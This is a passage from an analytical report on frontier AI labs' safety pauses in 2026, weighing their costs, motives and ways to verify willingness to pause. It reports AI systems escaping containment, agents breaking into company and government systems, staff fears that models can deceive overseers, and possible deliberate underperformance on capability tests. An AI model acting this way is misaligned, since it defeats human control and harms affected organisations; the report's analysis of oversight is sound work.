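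Continued research would also recover some of the lost time. In an example in its safety policy, Anthropic assumes that training methods become three times as efficient in their use of computing power in a normal year, which is a gain of about 14% in six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days if started in November would then take about 79 days if started in January, so the finished model would be 31 days late instead of 42. If methods were improving at twice the normal speed, the run would take about 70 days and the model would be only about 22 days late. These figures assume that the company would use the gain to finish sooner rather than to build a stronger model.

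Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Amodei said that more than 100 others would follow. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists the teams they come from as RL, pretraining and inference. The transfers should make it harder to recover the time lost to the delay. A company that was only waiting for its next scheduled run would want those people working on it. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, cited the transfers as a reason to see the announcement as more than a delay.

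A third commenter, Jacob Young, thought that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. This is plausible at Anthropic, where employees have criticised the company in public and many must know when the run was due to start. Shareholders could also sue a listed company whose chief executive had misled them about its plans. An invented delay therefore seems unlikely. It is easier to imagine that the delay was real but slowed the company less than it appeared to, because the company had other useful work for its computers.

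RogerDearnaley also said that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks and still have roughly the same position in the race as before OpenAI's troubles began. That makes the delay less risky than it would have been in the spring, though Anthropic passed up a chance to pull further ahead.

### Who decides when the delay ends

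Amodei wrote that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He gave no measure of progress that would satisfy the company. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and may form a view, but the company decides whether to wait longer.

The November delay is harder for outsiders to judge because there was no accident. After OpenAI's model escaped in September, anyone could ask whether OpenAI had closed the escape route and whether the automatic shutdown now worked. Anthropic has said only that it wanted better security and alignment, not what was inadequate about either. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but Anthropic could publish a standard for alignment without helping anyone steal a model.

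Anthropic set similar standards in the spring, when its teams had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their usual work. That effort began in early April and most teams finished by early summer, so it took roughly two months or more. The November delay has a more demanding standard but may be as short as six weeks, although staff transfers that began earlier give the work a head start.

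Lifland's more basic objection to the length is that six weeks cannot make much difference to the largest risk, because he does not believe researchers are even a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He favours an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would use it to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

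Amodei answers that the risks depend on how carefully a company builds each model, and that the right choices can make them "very small". If he is right, a few weeks spent on better security and training could be well worth it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts his claim without arguing for it. He largely agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with present-day systems, but he disagrees about superintelligence, for which he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

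Amodei's partial reply to the complaint that Anthropic judges itself is that the law should block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Johnson reports that he also considered limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers training pauses because they give companies a reason to make their technology safer. A federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted. Until such a law passes, Anthropic alone decides when its delay should end. On 3 December, Rojas was still reporting a start in January.

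### What 14 days amounts to

The waiting period addresses a more specific worry, that a model with hidden faults could help build its successor and pass those faults on before anyone noticed. Lotz reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

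Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It announced Mythos Preview in April. The average interval between these models was about 80 days, so a 14-day wait is a little over a sixth of the average interval.

A 14-day wait loses less than 14 days of work, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 25% faster, the work they do in those 14 days would have taken 11.2 days with it, so they lose 2.8 days. If it would double their speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore slows the company very little when each model is only slightly better than the last, and more when a model is a big improvement, which is when caution is most useful.

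Some of the wait may add no delay. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, so a two-week wait could have overlapped with testing that would have happened anyway. The wait would still have kept Mythos out of capability research until about 10 March and given the company two weeks to watch how it behaved in other work.

For the law, Amodei suggests a much longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next, according to Nolan. At the recent rate of about one model every 80 days, a 90-day wait would nearly always leave researchers working on capabilities with a model at least one generation old, because its successor would usually be out before they could use it. If new models doubled the researchers' speed, each 90-day wait would delay their work by 45 days.

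Anthropic's trial is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. In its safety policy, too, the company asks more of the industry than it will do alone. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capability research, and it can end the trial at any time. One strength of the trial is that, unlike any of the company's earlier pauses, it applies to every new frontier model whether or not anyone has found a problem.

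## What the pauses cost, what continued, and which labs announced none

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their restraint in 2026 cost them something, but neither has published a total. The amount matters because almost any company could accept a pause that cost it little. Outsiders can estimate it only roughly, from the work that continued during each pause, model release dates, and the reactions of customers and investors.

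### The work that went on

Both companies kept selling their existing models throughout. 吴 reports that OpenAI's September halt covered only internal research, and that ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running as normal. OpenAI also held its annual developer conference during the halt. Rojas reports that Anthropic's November delay does not change the availability of its current models.

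| | **What continued** | **What outsiders can see of the cost** |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July and August** | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI said it might be Critical |
| **OpenAI, September** | ChatGPT and other products | One abandoned training run |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Sales, RL in lower-risk environments | No figure |
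| **Anthropic, from November** | Sales of current models, research with unreleased ones | At least six weeks on the next generation, and no general release of new frontier models |

OpenAI's research does not seem to have slowed much. In early September, days after Astra's release, the company wrote that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that on 8 September the company revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run only 11 days earlier, so either it already had a model stronger than Astra before the hold ended, or it needed less than two weeks of further training to get one. In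 either case, the hold can't have set its research back very far.

Anthropic also kept using its unreleased models. Mills notes that in November one of the company's mathematicians used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### OpenAI's "real competitive cost"

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They used this to argue for shared rules that would keep cautious labs from falling behind. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stress the competitive disadvantage, which it did not quantify.

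The clearest loss was the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 by early December, so it went without a model newer than Astra for about two months at most.

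OpenAI's market position did get worse that autumn. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. The growth stopped at about the time of the September halt, which fits OpenAI's claim.

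However, the insiders Landymore cites blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and said that customers had not increased their spending. The pauses could have made GPT-6.2 weaker, since OpenAI had moved effort into security and thrown away a training run, but this is a guess. OpenAI also had older problems that the two-week halt in RL did not cause. Altman told Time that the company had made "missteps" in its products and had fallen behind in pretraining, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*.

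The revenue figures give a rough upper limit on what the pauses cost OpenAI. If $50 billion was 20% below the company's hopes, it had hoped for $62.5 billion, a gap of about $1 billion a month. Even if the pauses caused the whole gap, which is very unlikely, they cost OpenAI a fifth of its expected sales for a time, which would be painful but survivable.

The direct costs are at the other end of the range. Experts told Fortune in August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The estimate excludes the engineers' time, the new monitoring and the delayed research, which together surely cost more.

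Anthropic also stopped some training in the summer and still pulled ahead of OpenAI, which makes it even harder to blame the pauses for OpenAI's troubles. A lab's products and customers seem to have mattered more in 2026 than a few weeks of lost training.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay, Axios reported. On that view, a lab that fixes the problem in two weeks has done its job, and losing more money wouldn't make its pause any better. This is a good standard for judging whether OpenAI behaved responsibly in the summer, but it doesn't help predict whether OpenAI would stop for a year. To predict that, we need to see the company choose safety when it is expensive.

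### Did investors treat the delay as a loss?

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November, after Amodei announced the delay, according to Nolan. Anthropic had listed at about $1.5 trillion, 7% of which is roughly $100 billion. Investors would normally have sold if they thought the company had just given up something valuable.

But the company may have had reasons to pause other than the delay itself. The previous weekend's encryption rumours, which some experts thought overblown, would have made its technology look stronger. Postponing a very large training run also defers its cost.

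The shares were volatile anyway, and a 7% move in one morning was small compared with their other swings. They had fallen below their offer price within a week of the listing, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

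Investors probably didn't see six weeks as a serious loss. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who called the delay "very substantial" by the standards of the race. A company's value depends on its expected profits over decades, so losing half of a three-month lead could matter a great deal to engineers but hardly at all to shareholders. The reaction makes another short delay easier for Anthropic, since its managers now have less reason to fear a collapse in the share price, but it also makes such a delay weaker evidence of sacrifice.

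### What six or twelve months would put at risk

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47% on the quarter before. The figures come from the company's November securities filing, which Fortune summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Suppose that a training pause stopped this growth completely but lost no existing customers. The cost would then depend on how fast revenue would otherwise have grown:

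| | **Six-month pause** | **Twelve-month pause** |
|---|---|---|
| **47% growth each quarter** | $28 billion | $127 billion |
| **20% growth each quarter** | $11 billion | $42 billion |

The lower row is probably more accurate, because growth had already slowed from about 144% the quarter before. In both rows, doubling the length of the pause roughly quadruples the loss, since each quarter's growth would have built on the last. The real loss could be much larger if existing customers left for a rival's better model.

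Anthropic's spending commitments make lost growth more dangerous. The filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet those bills only if its sales keep growing quickly. During a pause, the company could still use the computers to serve customers or do safety research, but it is counting on having much more to sell in a few years.

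OpenAI is in a weaker position. It has committed about $750 billion to data centres up to 2030, according to the investment newsletter writer Sharp (2026), in *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. Landymore reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter and was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. Two more quarters of losses like that would total $27 billion, more than the whole round. A pause would save some training costs, but OpenAI would be asking investors for money with no stronger model on the way.

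Sharp also points out that some of OpenAI's contracts are with big technology companies, which already count on the income. A long pause could hurt firms that had no part in the decision, and they would probably press OpenAI to resume.

Anthropic could afford a long pause more easily. It raised $81 billion from its listing, and its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. For at least the first six months, a cash shortage is unlikely to force it to resume training, and losing its lead would be a bigger worry.

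### Other reasons to stop

Companies can have several reasons for a decision and announce only the most flattering one. Critics of the labs could point to four main other reasons.

**Short computing capacity.** A lab without enough chips could pause training to serve its customers and describe the pause as a safety measure. OpenAI was short of capacity in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of it, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But this shortage came after the July and August measures, and it resulted from demand for a model that OpenAI released only when the main holds were over. When capacity was tightest, OpenAI had already restarted its largest RL run, and it turned away customers instead of stopping the run. The September halt may have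 freed some chips two weeks later, though OpenAI also discarded work it had paid for.

Anthropic's reliance on expensive short-term contracts shows that it was short of capacity too, so delaying a pretraining run would have eased the shortage somewhat. But the staff transfers are evidence against capacity being the main reason for the delay. Anthropic moved some of its inference team, which works on running models for users, to safety and security. A company mainly worried about capacity would want to keep those engineers where they were.

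**Legal exposure.** OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, and by September its agents had also caused trouble on government websites. Condon reports that they found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. The evaluator Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack one of the department's sites, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. A company that knew all this and carried on as before would find it hard to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

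Avoiding liability is a plausible motive for the halts that followed accidents, but a less plausible one for Anthropic's November delay. It is also compatible with concern for safety, because liability is supposed to make companies stop when their products may hurt somebody. But a pause made for this reason would be weaker evidence that a lab would stop over harms nobody could sue for.

**Government pressure.** OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate, TechSpot reported. The threat may have affected the announcement, but OpenAI had probably begun its two-week pause in July, before Sanders made it. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump.

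The administration, however, opposed a pause. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause, saying China would not pause either, according to Curi and colleagues. Axios reported that OpenAI had told the administration about the Astra delay voluntarily. So pressure from the executive branch does not explain the pauses. Fear of future laws might explain part of them, since a company that appears responsible may get gentler rules. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, warned that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

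**Preparation for a stock market listing.** Karpf notes that Anthropic called for slower progress in September, while it was ahead of its competitors and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown would help such a company keep its lead, but a pause by the leader alone shrinks it. Anthropic also announced its November delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which it sold them.

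OpenAI's case is different because it has not yet listed its shares. It published its claim that the pauses had set it back against competitors four days before newspapers reported that its revenue was flat. A company that has fallen behind would rather investors believe it slowed down for safety than that its latest model disappointed customers. This gives OpenAI a motive to exaggerate how much the pauses hurt it, but little motive to pause, because slower growth hurts a company that is preparing to list.

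None of these explanations covers all the pauses. Legal exposure fits the summer and September halts best, but Anthropic's delay is harder to explain without some real concern about the next models. The company could have earned goodwill with less sacrifice by promising another report or outside review.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have not announced any safety pause in training. According to Axios, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents by mid-August, so these three also had incidents to respond to.

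A delayed model at Google, Meta or xAI should not count in the company's favour unless the company says that safety was the reason. Such delays are sometimes mentioned as possible hidden pauses, but a launch can slip for reasons unrelated to restraint, such as poor test results or an unfinished data centre. Outsiders usually see only that the model is late. Meta did cite safety for holding back its Muse agent, but that was only a withheld release.

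If a lab announced no pause, there are at least four possible explanations. It may have had no dangerous result, or it may not have looked hard enough to find one. It may have paused without telling anyone, or it may have found something alarming and carried on.

According to 吴, Anthropic searched records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs to find its three cases of unauthorised access, and two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A lab that never made such a search could honestly report that it knew of no incident, and so look safer than Anthropic even though it had been less careful.

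The third possibility also has precedents. OpenAI's two-week pause was probably over before the public heard about it, and Anthropic disclosed its April freeze only at the end of August.

How much silence should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely a lab is to talk. Suppose you begin by thinking that there is a 50% chance that a particular lab paused some training for safety in 2026. If a lab that had paused would have disclosed it by now with a probability of 60%, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 29%:

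0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

If the probability of disclosure were 90%, your estimate should fall to about 9%. The 90% figure may be more realistic by December, because labs received praise, and in one case a higher share price, for announcing their restraint in August and November. So the three silent labs probably made no comparable pause. But we can't conclude from their silence that they never would, especially if they have not yet trained a model that frightened them as much as Astra frightened OpenAI.

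There is some sign that a lab can gain while its competitor pauses. According to Sharp's headline, both Google and Anthropic "smashed" OpenAI. Anthropic had announced a pause and Google had not, so the comparison doesn't show that avoiding a pause made the difference. OpenAI's managers can still see from it that customers will not wait for them.

### What staff feared in November

A week before Amodei announced the delay, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said recent advances had made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that researchers had no technical solution yet. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies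 to stop training new models entirely.

One researcher said of models smarter than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully." Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that their leaders would put profits first.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people are also a tiny fraction of the many thousands the two companies employ. But the account agrees with what senior staff, including Pachocki and Hubinger, have said under their own names. It is better evidence of a serious dispute than of how many employees are on each side.

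If these employees are right, labs will soon give up more by pausing. OpenAI ended its earlier pauses once it had found and fixed specific faults. A lab that does not know how to control its newest model has no obvious date for resuming. Any models it withheld would also be worth far more than those it withheld in earlier years.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had already delayed pretraining to improve security. Six days later Amodei gave the length of that delay and, Eadicicco reported, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Some staff at both companies wanted to stop training new models, but neither company told Axios that it would consider doing so.

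## What could show willingness to pause in advance

Some employees at the two leading labs think nobody knows how to control their newest models. If they are right, the next pause may have to last months or years, and outsiders would like to know beforehand whether a lab would accept that. A lab's promise to pause is poor evidence, because a lab that would never pause can make the same promise.

### Why a promise proves so little

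*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that people who want others to believe their threats and promises must give up some of their own freedom, so that breaking their word would leave them worse off than keeping it. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire will expect it to fight. A lab that can rewrite its safety framework at any time can still back out of a promise to pause.

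Michael Spence, another economist, studied a related problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how able an applicant is. In Spence's model, a degree can reveal ability even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find studying harder. Only able people will then think the degree worth the effort. A signal that is equally hard for everyone to send reveals much less.

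A lab could show that it is willing to pause by giving an outside body the power to stop its training runs. A lab that would stop anyway in serious danger gives up fairly little by doing this, mainly risking that the outsider stops a run needlessly, while a lab that means to carry on regardless gives up the freedom it most wants to keep. Spending a billion dollars on safety testing is weaker evidence, because it costs both kinds of lab the same amount and either might do it to improve its reputation.

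### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, you think there is a 20% chance that a particular lab would accept a long, costly pause. The lab then makes a short one. You believe 90% of willing labs would have done this, but so would 60% of unwilling ones, because a short pause costs the lab little and earns praise. Out of 100 such labs, 18 of the 20 willing ones and 48 of the 80 unwilling ones would pause. So 18 of the 66 labs that pause are willing, which raises your estimate from 20% to about 27%.

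Now suppose the lab instead takes a binding step, such as giving an outsider the power to stop a run. Perhaps 50% of willing labs would do this, but only 5% of unwilling ones. The other willing labs would refuse because they fear an outsider's mistakes.

| What the lab does | Willing labs that do this (of 20) | Unwilling labs that do this (of 80) | Chance that the lab is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
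| **Makes a short pause** | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| **Takes a binding step** | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| **Declines a binding step** | 10 | 76 | 12% |

The last row matters because if a lab has had a fair chance to bind itself and has declined, that is evidence against its willingness to pause.

Combining signs is easier with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Willing labs are 1.5 times as likely as unwilling ones to make the short pause (90 ÷ 60) and 10 times as likely to take the binding step (50 ÷ 5). If a lab does both, multiplying the starting odds by 1.5 and 10 gives odds of 15 to 4, or about a 79% chance that it is willing.

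You can multiply like this only if the two signs are independent within each group. Among willing labs, those that paused must be just as likely as the others to take the binding step, and the same must hold among unwilling labs. If every lab that takes the binding step also makes short pauses, the pause adds no information once you know about the binding step, and the answer stays at 71%.

Signs that a real lab is willing to pause often overlap. A scandal can lead a company to pause, write a critical report on itself and promise outside review, all within a few weeks. Anyone who treats these as three independent signs is partly counting the scandal three times.

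### Triggers and restart rules written in advance

Before testing a model, a lab can publicly name a test and the score at which it will stop development. A lab that does not intend to stop would avoid a score its next model might reach, so a score close to what current models achieve is much better evidence of willingness to pause than a distant one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of this. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest danger, but its safety committee does not have to act on those scores. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts is clear but stops only one job at a time. Anthropic has a numerical threshold for the speed of AI progress, but crossing it does not require a halt.

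Even a clear threshold for stopping can fail if people disagree about whether a model has crossed it, so a commitment also needs to name who decides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data, but this access did not settle the question. If crossing that threshold had obliged Anthropic to stop, Anthropic itself would, under present arrangements, have ruled on the disagreement.

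A lab should also publish its conditions for restarting. In September OpenAI listed the checks it would complete before resuming, but not the results it needed. In November Anthropic wrote only that it had to be satisfied with its progress before resuming.

A stricter rule might require testers to try 300 times to escape from the training environment and fail every time. If the attempts were independent, the lab could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 such attempts would succeed, because at a success rate of one in 100, the chance of 300 straight failures is about 5% (0.99^300). The lab could still cheat by choosing weak testers, and honest testers could miss an escape route that a cleverer model would find.

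### OpenAI's proposal to limit measured capability

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November has two principles. OpenAI describes the first as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and the second as a duty to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

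Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. Over *N* such pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln *p*) ÷ *N*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. A lab can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, before the model has any tools it could use to do harm. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a training run early, which few of the labs' current rules would do.

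Perplexity scores are comparable only if labs use the same passages and divide the text in the same way, and a model that has already seen the passages in training will look better than it is. More importantly, perplexity misses much of what makes a model dangerous. RL can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The software around a model matters too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that a better "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

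A lab near the limit would also have a reason to make its model look less capable. AI Futures Project, discussing capability limits in general, thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which would reveal hidden ability, and by using AI to search the lab's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

Constantin notes that OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Altman and Brockman write only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They would also loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, so a limit might rise just as a model approached it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

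OpenAI's proposal has some value, because a shared measure would make a real limit easier to negotiate. But it is weak evidence of OpenAI's own willingness to stop, since it asks every lab to accept limits that do not yet exist. OpenAI could strengthen the proposal without waiting for other labs by publishing the score at which it would stop its own next training run.

### What embedded evaluators can do

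In September, Amodei said embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. He called this "the key step for verifiability" of any promise about pace. METR began such work at Anthropic in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

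EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain agreed kinds of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides which information qualifies.

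An earlier agreement let Anthropic veto an entire review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that the company redacted nothing. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had little to reveal.

Secrecy became a bigger problem with deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its interpretation of the redacted evidence.

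Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against depending on that kind of trust. She works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety because the companies' claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to prove or disprove. She wants investigators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to reach their own view. Those scientists could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring friendly ones.

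Whether METR is too friendly with AI companies is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and not independent enough to be a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some at METR would have to withdraw from an audit.

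METR's published work suggests that these ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the company's February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. But Anthropic still decides whether to continue, and it went on to build stronger models.

Anthropic is also bringing in a much bigger evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so a long pause could hurt its sales. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend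 financially on the company they evaluate, and it has set a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support them.

A lab unwilling to pause might well let evaluators in, because they reassure customers and legislators and cannot stop anything. Their presence is therefore only modest evidence of willingness. They are more useful for checking other signs, such as whether a lab really postponed a training run or met its own conditions for restarting.

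### Who could order a lab to stop

No frontier lab has announced that an outside body can stop its training runs. The closest arrangement is at Anthropic, which needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust if its justification for going ahead rests largely on other companies' dangerous models. But Anthropic could avoid needing that approval by relying on a different argument.

A lab could sign a contract giving an outside body the power to pause its development. The contract would have to be hard to cancel, and the body would need its own income and enough expertise to recognise danger. The body might still pause development too rarely because it came to share the lab's outlook, or too often because nobody would blame it for losing the benefits of a model that was never built.

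Amodei wants the government to have the power instead. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism. A companion proposal from Anthropic, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would fine offenders a share of their global annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, even a 1% fine would be about $680 million, compared with the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53.

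The June version covered releases, so a lab could still have built and used a dangerous model internally. In November, in a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposed that the government should also be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. He would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

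Anthropic risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass, so the proposal may reveal little about its willingness to pause. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The new Congress is more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would have to survive a veto by a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

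Some details of the proposal count in Amodei's favour. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he argues that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with. A company that wanted a weak federal law for its own protection would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Amodei has also promised money to support the June proposals. If Anthropic spent heavily to support a bill that could halt its own training, and kept doing so once the bill had a real chance of passing, that would be much better evidence than an essay.

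A narrower bipartisan bill, proposed in July 2026, is already before Congress. It would require companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face. Such an emergency power suits a system that is already causing alarm, but it would be harder to use against a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months.

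A law that forces a lab to stop would make the lab's willingness matter less, and could also make it easier for the lab to stop willingly. In the two-lab model, many labs will pause if they expect their rival to pause too, and an enforceable law would give them good reason to expect that.

### Checking how labs use their computers

Training a frontier model takes a large number of chips, so auditors could look for a pause in a lab's computing records. AI Futures Project proposes that the government require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers, perhaps 70%, and another share, perhaps 25%, for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause, because the company would have no computing power left to train a new frontier model.

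Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements. Auditors can check a quantity of computing power more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to declare their models safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist this. It also worries that a government could use safety judgements to punish a company it disliked, whereas a computing limit applies to everyone equally.

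Companies could get around a computing limit by generating training data before the limit took effect, or by paying another firm to generate it. Their engineers could also keep finding ways to run models with less computing power. The group would ban buying AI-generated data, but admits that human engineers would keep making improvements. It also concedes that most of the extra time gained from a fixed limit would come while models are still fairly weak, when the time is less valuable.

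*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes computing power as an important source of leverage, since the chips come from a very specific supply chain. But it warns that international restraint could concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs the system.

No frontier lab has announced an audit of this kind. One would have been useful in November, when outsiders wondered whether Anthropic would use the computers reserved for pretraining to do more RL. An auditor could have checked where the computing power went without revealing how the company trains its models.

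### Contracts, cash and drills

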